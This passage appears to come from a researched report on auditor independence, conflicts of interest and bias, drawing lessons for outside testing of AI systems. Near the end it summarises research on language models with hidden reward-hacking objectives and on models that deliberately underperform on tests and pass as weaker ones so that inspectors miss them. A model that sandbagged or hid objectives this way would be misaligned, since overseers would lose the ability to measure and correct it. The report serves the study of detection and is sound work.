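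The required calculation is simple. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The auditor divides the women's selection rate, 42%, by the men's, 50%, to get an "impact ratio" of 0.84. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a tool may be discriminating. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

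Deciding which applicants to count is the difficult part. If ten more people applied without stating their sex, and all ten were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 38% and the ratio to 0.76. An auditor who left those ten out would report a passing ratio.

Under the rules, auditors largely decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to Cen and Alur (2024) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Different ways of constructing test data can produce very different results. An auditor may use test data only if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023). Someone has to understand statistical significance to apply that rule, but the city does not require the auditor to understand it.

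In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found only 13 different audit reports on employers' websites. They could not tell how many employers without an audit were breaking the law, because each employer has wide discretion to decide whether the law covers its software. About 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 reports were above 0.8, but a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

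In the largest study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a team of six spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the public could no longer compare them.

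Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits lacked some data on applicants' race and sex, combined results in ways that readers could not follow, and used test data in questionable ways. Many of the tools could have fallen below the 0.8 threshold if the applicants with missing data had fared badly. The audits also relied on measures that did not match how employers used the tools. For tools that score candidates, for example, the law requires audits to count how many people in each group scored above the median, but that number is of little use to an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

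Better-qualified auditors would have prevented only some of these problems. An expert in statistics could have produced many of the same reports, since the median comes from the city's rules and employers control the data. In an earlier study summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed. The auditors also worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that dishonest firms could choose whichever approach gave the best result. An exam would not keep such firms out, because choosing misleading numbers also takes skill.

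The city's checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

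The gap between 1 and 17 is probably due in large part to how DCWP did its reviews. The agency had a formal workbook for investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither for these decisions. The Comptroller's figure counts potential violations, and DCWP declined to commit to investigating them fully, so nobody has established how many were real. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to consult the technology office in future.

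### Proposals for accreditation

In its assurance roadmap of September 2025, the British government chose to begin with individual assessors. It planned to bring professional bodies and other organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. These would be first steps towards a professional certification scheme.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for accrediting auditors of frontier AI. Auditors would first earn a basic accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then could add endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or measuring what a model can do. Organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their staff's credentials and their systems for checking their own work. Governments might require this before accepting an organisation's audits of AI they plan to buy. People without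 accreditation could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

The plan also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This nonprofit would inspect audits, withdraw accreditation from poor auditors and set standards, subject to final government approval. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people able to challenge the auditors it oversees. To make it harder for one government or industry to control, several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. The body would also need technical staff. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the authority to check bias audits but overlooked most of the potential problems.

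Assessors support accreditation too. Brown told Fathom that it is the first thing he would build. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argued that people will always suspect bias when clients pay for their own assessments, so accreditors should oversee assessors and enforce the rules. Both men work for established firms, which could probably obtain accreditation more easily than new competitors.

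Fixed credentials can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that standards usually take years to revise, while AI can change greatly within months. An exam written in 2023 would have concentrated on chatbots and included few questions about agents that work unsupervised for hours. Assessors may also prepare for the exam instead of for the work. To keep standards current, Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit stable and letting the methods change, as the PCAOB does with its general principles. That helps with audit standards, but someone would still have to update the exams.

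Entry requirements could also exclude capable people. Many of the best testers of language models are young researchers or self-taught security specialists, and a rule requiring five years in AI management would exclude most of them. Brundage and colleagues note that many university researchers, including graduate students, already have much of the technical skill that audits need, and suggest giving them extra training. They also propose limited roles for people without accreditation, which would help beginners gain experience, though a brilliant outsider would still need an accredited firm to work with. The Code of Practice's lists of alternatives and equivalents are more open, but they leave more room for argument about who qualifies.

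No study appears to have compared certified and uncertified assessors of AI, although researchers have studied how training affects factory auditors. Testing assessors' skill directly would avoid some of the problems with credentials. Organisers of proficiency tests for medical laboratories send out samples whose contents they know and check the laboratories' results. An accreditor of AI assessors could do the same with models that contain planted faults, such as a sepsis model that relies on antibiotic prescriptions. Anyone could enter, whatever their background, and the accreditor could plant new kinds of fault each year. Building realistic models would be expensive, and planted faults may be easier to find than unknown ones.

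Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These checks would expose careless or eccentric work. The checks would be less useful if the auditors had all taken the same course and passed the same exam, because they might then agree while missing the same faults.

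## Controlled experiments on independence, access and bias

Environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, were unreliable despite their qualifications. The state required the four members of each audit team to have degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and recertified the team every two years. Yet in 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said that the audits produced unreliable information. The auditors depended on income from the factories they audited, and a team of economists persuaded the regulator to let them change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the factories.

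Such an experiment is more informative than a comparison of existing auditors because it assigns factories to the two groups at random. The groups start out alike on average, so a large difference between them at the end probably comes from the change.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants, in which 240 stayed under the usual system and 233 moved to a new one.

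| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

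A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors who charged 24,000 rupees were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

To learn the true pollution levels, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also checked some of the plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also favoured numbers that would not attract attention. In their reports, 73% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

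Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as passing. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%.

The researchers could check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms, because 15 of the 34 firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant under the new system. It had the same skills and instruments at both kinds of plant, so the difference came from its incentives. In DeAngelo's terms, the new system clearly made auditors more willing to disclose a problem. It probably also made them more likely to find one, since an auditor who takes no samples can't find a problem.

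The new system led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

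The trial tested the whole package, so its results can't separate the effects of each part. Duflo and colleagues thought the parts depended on one another, because random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable if plants can still choose their auditors, even with repeat measurements. The timing gives some evidence about the reward for accuracy. When it began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. But every auditor in the new system got the reward at once, so something else that changed that January could explain part of the jump.

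Proposals to pay AI assessors from a common fund would copy only one row of the table, and the Gujarat result gives no reason to expect that this change alone would cut false passes by 80%. Repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange for AI. The engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later, but a second assessor of an AI system needs the developer to keep the same version of the model available.

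### Judgement that leans towards the client

Assessing most faults in AI systems takes more judgement than measuring the smoke from a boiler, so an assessor with a stake in the answer may get it wrong while trying to be fair, unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a reading.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American firms. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The accounting rules gave no clear answer to any of the cases, and the company's proposed accounting always pushed the limits of those rules. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

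The difference is modest, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about four times in a hundred if the imagined employer had no effect. The auditors also valued the companies slightly more generously when working for them, but that gap could be due to chance. But these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". They also had no real client waiting for their answer.

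For their second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller, who were negotiating the sale of a company, and an adviser to each. The advisers first reported to their clients on what the company was worth, then wrote a second valuation that only the researchers would see. The researchers told them to make this one as impartial as possible, and paid an extra $3 to any adviser who came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

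Sellers' advisers privately put the company's value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they estimated that it accounted for only about $1 million of the gap of almost $8 million.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's result, and some a small payment that the client could top up afterwards. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A third experiment paid every adviser a fixed $9 and varied how well adviser and client knew each other. Sellers' advisers still gave valuations about $5 million higher than buyers' advisers did. When advisers could bet on their accuracy, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million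 of the experts, but only 25% were.

Apollo Research and OpenAI both rule out payment that depends on an assessment's result. This is sensible, but these experiments suggest that an assessor on a flat fee can still become biased towards the client's view. The $3 bonus was small, and a larger reward for accuracy might have worked better, as it seems to have done in Gujarat. The advisers had also begun by taking a side, which an auditor is not supposed to do. Their position is most like that of a firm that helps a developer design its safeguards and later judges them, so the experiments are better evidence for separating consulting from auditing than for any particular way of paying auditors.

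Bazerman and other colleagues argued in 1997 that it was "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective under the usual arrangements. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* reports contrary evidence. People playing auditors in a laboratory game showed self-serving bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that used social pressure to make members conform to the group's goals. If that holds outside the laboratory, a professional body with strong norms might partly replace a payment rule. The effect would depend on the group's goals, since a company's internal testers also belong to a group, and that group may want to launch the system.

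### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Accountants judging an imaginary case have little at stake, and the advisers were amateurs. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested experienced professionals who believed the work was real.

Researchers offered forensic psychiatrists and psychologists a free two-day workshop on the tests that courts use to judge how dangerous a sex offender is. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work on what they thought was a state agency's large batch of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later, 108 of them met a lawyer and each scored the same four offender files. The researchers had randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.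 The grant summary on Grantome adds that the lawyer hinted at future paid work.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference for a single offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts. Not every expert favoured the side they thought had hired them. The experiment compares the two sides only with each other, so it does not show which was closer to the truth.

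Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* explains that the bias was stronger on the PCL-R than on the other instrument, the Static-99R. The PCL-R measures psychopathy and asks the expert to judge an offender's character, while the Static-99R is more structured and leaves less to opinion. An AI assessor who counts how many sepsis patients a model flagged therefore has less room for bias than one who decides whether a chatbot's answer would "substantially" help a poisoner. Writing the scoring rules before the test starts should reduce the room for bias, although somebody still has to choose the rules.

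Telling experts about bias may not convince them that they are biased themselves. After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard reports in *Bias in the Court* that this did little to change how they saw themselves. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, told the magazine that people in his field accept that bias exists but sincerely believe their own opinions are free of it.

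### Testing only what should work

Some testing errors have nothing to do with the client. A tester can try to confirm that a program does what its specification describes, or look for situations that the specification does not mention. If a specification says that a telephone field accepts digits, a tester trying to confirm this types in digits, while a more suspicious tester also tries a plus sign, because people use it for foreign numbers.

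*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which testers of varying expertise mostly tried the functions that the specification described. Testers with more expertise or a more complete specification did this somewhat less, but they still did it. In a follow-up, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) found this bias under every condition they tried. In some cases it was stronger when the program contained errors, which is when it does most harm.

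In a later experiment in the Finnish city of Oulu, researchers measured this habit by asking master's students to design tests for an application that plays music and recommends concerts. They identified 18 possible tests that followed the specification and 50 sensible ones that went beyond it. Each of the 42 students whose work they included covered a larger share of the 18 than of the 50, although their lecturers had taught them to think beyond the specification. More than 80% of the students had less than six months' testing experience, so professionals might do better.

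Half the students had 30 minutes and the rest had 60. The shorter time made no detectable difference to the balance of their tests. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, then repeated the experiment three times and analysed all four sets of results together. This time they found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias, which shows how little a null result from 42 people can prove. The finding also gives some experimental support to David Robinson's complaint about rushed launches at OpenAI, because a hurried tester may run a reasonable number of tests and still leave out the ones that would have found faults.

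The Oulu students had not written the application, so they were independent and had no reason to protect it, but they still tested mainly what should work. A separate team at the sepsis vendor could likewise test everything in the specification without checking whether the alarms come before the antibiotics.

Using AI to design tests may not remove confirmation bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, presented in October 2025, reports preliminary evidence that a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 had the same bias when it designed tests. That model is now old, so the result may not hold for current ones. As a remedy, the paper proposes having several AI agents work on the tests together.

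### Authors and other testers on the same code

The most direct way to test Myers's advice would be to give the same program to its author and to a stranger, allow both the same time, and count the faults each one found. There seems to be no such published experiment, even though programmers have repeated the advice since 1979.

University courses have come close to comparing how well people test their own programs with how well others test them. *Using Peer Review to Teach Software Testing* (Smith, Tessler and colleagues, 2012) describes a programming class of 51 students at the University of Texas at Austin. Pairs of students handed in a program, and four other pairs tried to break it without knowing whose it was. The teachers asked students about their attitudes but did not record what each pair found in its own program, which would have allowed the comparison. They decided against a control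 group because it might have given some students an unfair advantage in their grades. Students became more confident in their testing after the exercise, but confidence is a poor guide to how many faults they found.

Delgado-Pérez, Medina-Bulo and colleagues (2021), in *Mutation testing and self/peer assessment*, studied how people judge their own tests. Over three years, 20 students at the University of Cádiz wrote tests for a small program supplied by their teachers, then rated their own tests and a classmate's. A tool then made many copies of the program, each with a small fault, and counted how many of these faults the tests caught. After seeing the counts, the students thought considerably less of tests they had not changed. They overrated their work until they saw an impartial measure of it, but none of them had written the program, so the study provides no evidence about authors testing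 their own code.

### Models that grade their own answers

Language models make it much easier to compare authors with strangers as graders, because one model can grade its own answers and another's in seconds. The comparison matters in practice because developers and outside assessors often use a model to grade test answers that are too numerous for people to read.

Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that human readers considered just as good. The models could also often recognise their own writing. The better the researchers trained models to recognise it, the stronger the preference became, which suggests that recognition partly causes the preference.

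Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. In 2025 Dawei Li and colleagues found that a grader also favoured models trained on its own output, or on the output of a model from the same family. An assessor who avoids using a model to grade itself can still end up with a biased grader, and may not know it if the developer keeps the training data secret.

Models' preference for their own answers is partly justified. Also in 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues studied this preference using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were more often right. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model still tended to choose it over a correct one. This error matters most in safety tests, where grading is meant to catch the model's mistakes.

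An outside assessor who uses the developer's model to grade answers or read logs therefore brings an insider's blind spots into the assessment, even if the assessor is independently funded. Two fairly inexpensive remedies are to use graders from several unrelated model families and to have people check a sample, concentrating on the answers where the graders disagree.

### Teams that search for a planted fault

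To measure how access affects detection, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the testers do not. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues built one in 2025. They trained a language model to give whatever answers it expected to score highly with a reward model (a program that scores answers during training), even when users would not want them. The model would, for example, add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

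Four teams who knew nothing of this objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke odd behaviour, and using tools that pick out concepts in a model's internal calculations. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

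This result fits the argument that better access raises the chance of detection, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as less experience or bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one that arose by accident. The researchers had taught it partly through invented documents about reward models, which anyone who could search the training data could find, and an accidental objective would leave no such documents.

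In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests under certain conditions, and another team had to identify those models. Although the second team could question the models, look inside them or train them further, it could not reliably tell the deceptive models from the normal ones. Questioning failed because the deceptive models convincingly imitated a weaker model. A little extra training on one correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved normal models too, which produced false alarms.

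Everyone in these exercises was free to report whatever they found. Nobody seems to have run an AI trial in which testers have equal skill and access but differ in their independence. Organisers could give many teams the same model with a planted fault and tell half of them, chosen at random, that the developer will read their reports before deciding whom to hire next. Comparing each team's working notes with its report would show whether it found the fault and whether it disclosed it.

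Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose that independent teams disclose 95% of the faults they find and dependent teams 50%, as in the invented example of an outsider and an insider. Even then, roughly 15 to 20 teams in each group would have to find the fault for the organisers to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. They would need far more if the true gap were as small as the accountants', 29% against 21%.

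## Statistical evidence from audits and reviews in other fields

Some industries produce so many inspection reports that researchers can compare assessors without running an experiment. These studies have much larger samples than the experiments, and one covers 28 million tests. But nobody assigned the assessors at random, so a group that reported fewer problems may have inspected better factories, cars or drugs.

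The number of problems an assessor reports may also be a poor guide to how many real ones it found. Suppose one assessor reports eight faults in the sepsis model, but four are misunderstandings, while another reports five, all real. Anyone who only counted reports would prefer the first assessor, although the second found more real faults. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence that does not come from the assessors. Engineers in Gujarat provided it by repeating the measurements, but few of these larger studies had evidence as good.

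| Field | How the assessors differed | Outside evidence of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Factory labour audits | Who paid, earlier visits, training | None |
| Vehicle emissions tests | Number of rivals nearby | Indirect |
| Credit ratings | Whether the borrower paid | Later defaults, in a follow-up study |
| Drug trials | Whether the drug's maker was the sponsor | None, only other trials of the same drugs |
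| Financial audits | How many failings inspectors had reported | Errors in the clients' accounts |

### Factory labour audits

Many brands hire auditing firms to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, underpayment and unsafe conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It estimated that auditors reported 6.5 violations on average when the brand paid for the audit, but 5.9 when the supplier or its agent paid.

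The researchers compared each factory with itself at different visits, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry. They also allowed for the number of auditors, earlier audits and whether the factory had advance notice. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and people at the auditing firm said the factory's record did not influence the decision. But the researchers accounted only for the country where a brand had its headquarters, not for the brand itself. A brand that makes its suppliers pay may also care less about working conditions and want a lighter audit, which could explain part of the gap.

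Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, even after adjusting for the usual fall from one audit to the next. Returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers or kept looking at the same things. Sending a new auditor addresses both problems, though that auditor has to learn how the factory works.

Teams reported more violations when their best-trained member had taken more in-house courses, at a rate of about one more violation for every seven courses (0.14 per course). These courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send its best-trained people to the worst factories on purpose. Graduate degrees made no significant difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than other teams,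 and the gap was almost as large as the one between supplier-paid and brand-paid audits.

Nobody rechecked the factories, so well-trained auditors may have found more real violations or just recorded more trivial ones. The count gave equal weight to a locked emergency exit and a poorly stocked first-aid box. Lenient audits can be dangerous. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Karachi a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked exits. In a second paper, also based on audit records, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when the auditors were highly trained, which suggests that the extra violations were not all trivial.

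The 8% fall in reported violations is much smaller than the 80% cut in false passes in Gujarat, but the Gujarat trial changed more than who paid the auditor. Suppliers in the larger study also had less opportunity to look for a more lenient auditor, because they were usually paying for an audit that a brand had ordered.

### Vehicle emissions tests

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing more cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and most garages would then lose those drivers' repair work too.

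A garage's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so among 100,000 cars, one more rival would mean about 70 fewer failures out of 7,000, or 1%. The first rival had about three times that effect.

Garages with many rivals nearby are often in cities, where people may own different cars or maintain them differently. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's age, mileage, make, model and district, but had no data on owners. They therefore looked at cases in which competition should not matter. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, were no more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition also made almost no difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, or for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate.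 Better maintenance of city cars would not easily explain all three results.

The researchers could not identify the false passes because they could not retest the cars. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports another sign of manipulation, from a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the rule changed, too soon for repairs to be a likely explanation.

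The New York study compares garages facing stronger and weaker competition. It does not compare independent testers with dependent ones, because all the garages that served the public depended on the people whose cars they tested. It still supports DeAngelo's argument that a client can get a better result by threatening to leave. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established garages did.

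### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, one agency paid by borrowers and another paid by investors rated the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, examined corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P changed who paid for its ratings, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the gap between the agencies disappeared. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation because it should have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, which Jiang and colleagues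 judged by the size of the expected fee and the weakness of the borrower's credit.

This comparison cannot show which ratings were right, so it cannot establish that payment corrupts judgement. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared the ratings with borrowers' later defaults and profits. After agencies began charging borrowers, they predicted defaults more accurately and sooner, relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that borrowers give more private information to an agency they have a contract with.

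The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Private information probably matters most for weak borrowers, and those are the companies whose ratings S&P raised. Some of the increase may have been a favour to clients and some a correction. A paid contract could similarly give an AI assessor a conflict of interest but also access to records that outsiders never see. The default figures suggest that the benefit of access can outweigh the harm from the conflict, at least in a market where rating agencies expect investors to notice bad ratings.

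Charging investors for ratings does not remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters favoured the position of the investor who was their client, and that they did so less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A hospital that has already bought the sepsis model might likewise prefer not to hear that the purchase was a mistake.

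### Company-sponsored drug trials

Pharmaceutical companies pay for many of the trials that test their own drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference.

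The design flaws that reviewers usually check for did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. This design accounts for the possibility that companies might sponsor trials of better drugs or choose weaker competitors to test them against. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49%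 more effective when its maker was a sponsor.

The sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average and had slightly older patients. When Oostrom allowed for how long each drug had been on the market, the effect shrank by almost a fifth. Most of the effect probably came from trials going unpublished, because sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. Oostrom estimated that including the unpublished trials would remove between half and nine tenths of the effect, depending on how many there were.

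The published record could therefore be misleading even if every published trial was honest. The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Other transparency rules followed soon afterwards, so registration may not explain all of the decline.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers trials of one cholesterol drug against another. It found that the odds of a significant result in favour of the tested drug were about 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 4 to 93. Mixed funding may weaken this association slightly. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry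 and 80% of those with mixed funding. But those trials were all highly cited, and successful trials may attract more citations than unsuccessful ones.

### Inspections of financial auditors

The PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms, inspects a selection of audits each year. Some of these audits examine a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in its accounts. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticised more of an audit firm's internal control audits, the firm responded by telling more clients that their controls were inadequate.

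An audit firm could give more adverse opinions just to protect itself from the next inspection. DeFond and Lennox therefore checked whether the opinions were warranted, and the published version of their paper reports that the firms gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time. This is the best evidence in these five fields that a change in oversight led assessors to report more true problems. The study controlled for lasting differences between audit firms and for changes that affected every firm in the same year, but a firm could still have changed for some other reason just after a bad inspection. Fees also rose, probably because the auditors did more work.

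"Going concern" warnings can also be a sign of poor auditing. Auditors issue them when they doubt that a company will survive the next year, and researchers have often taken more of these warnings as a sign of a stricter auditor. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia found that inspectors were more likely to find failings in audits that ended with such a warning. He suggests this is because some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer.

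Inspectors' counts of deficient audits also need careful interpretation. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency usually means the auditor collected too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led the company to correct its accounts. In the Center's longer count, published by NACD, an association of company directors, inspectors judged 1,451 of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, but only 37 led to a major correction. The Center has an interest in making deficiencies look harmless, and companies correct only the errors that somebody finds. Even so, its figures show that the number of deficient audits is a very different measure from the number of wrong accounts.

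Auditors also work harder when they expect a check. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that large audit firms' internal inspections were often predictable, so teams concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm went on to inspect. An AI assessor could do the same if it knew which of its reports a reviewer would read, which is a reason to keep the selection unpredictable.

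### What carries over to AI testing

A developer that can choose its assessor can look for a lenient one, much as a New York driver can. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly, but more auditors also give a developer more chances to find a lenient one, so they also want standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

The most practical lesson comes from the drug trials. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld an AI assessor's negative findings. If an assessor published a dated list of its planned tests before receiving the model, as drug researchers now do before a trial, readers would notice any missing results. The developer would have to agree to this in the contract.

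The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI testing. Emissions inspectors work to legal limits, and the factory auditors answered the same yes-or-no questions everywhere. Short and colleagues even left out topics that auditors interpreted differently from country to country. AI assessors have no common list of questions. If one assessor of the sepsis model counts a late alarm as a failure and another counts it as a success, the gap between their scores is not evidence of how independent they are.

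There are also too few AI assessments to analyse in this way. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6.5 reported problems to 5.9 would require about 270 assessments in each group, even if the counts within each group differed only through random variation. METR's list of evaluation reports has 15.

AI systems also change after the test. The rating studies worked because two agencies graded the same bond and researchers could wait years to see whether the borrower defaulted. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

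These obstacles are smaller for AI with a narrow task and a measurable outcome. A hospital learns within days which patients developed sepsis, so researchers could compare many vendors' test reports with patients' actual outcomes if each hospital recorded which version of the model it used.

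## Developers' results compared with outside results for AI systems

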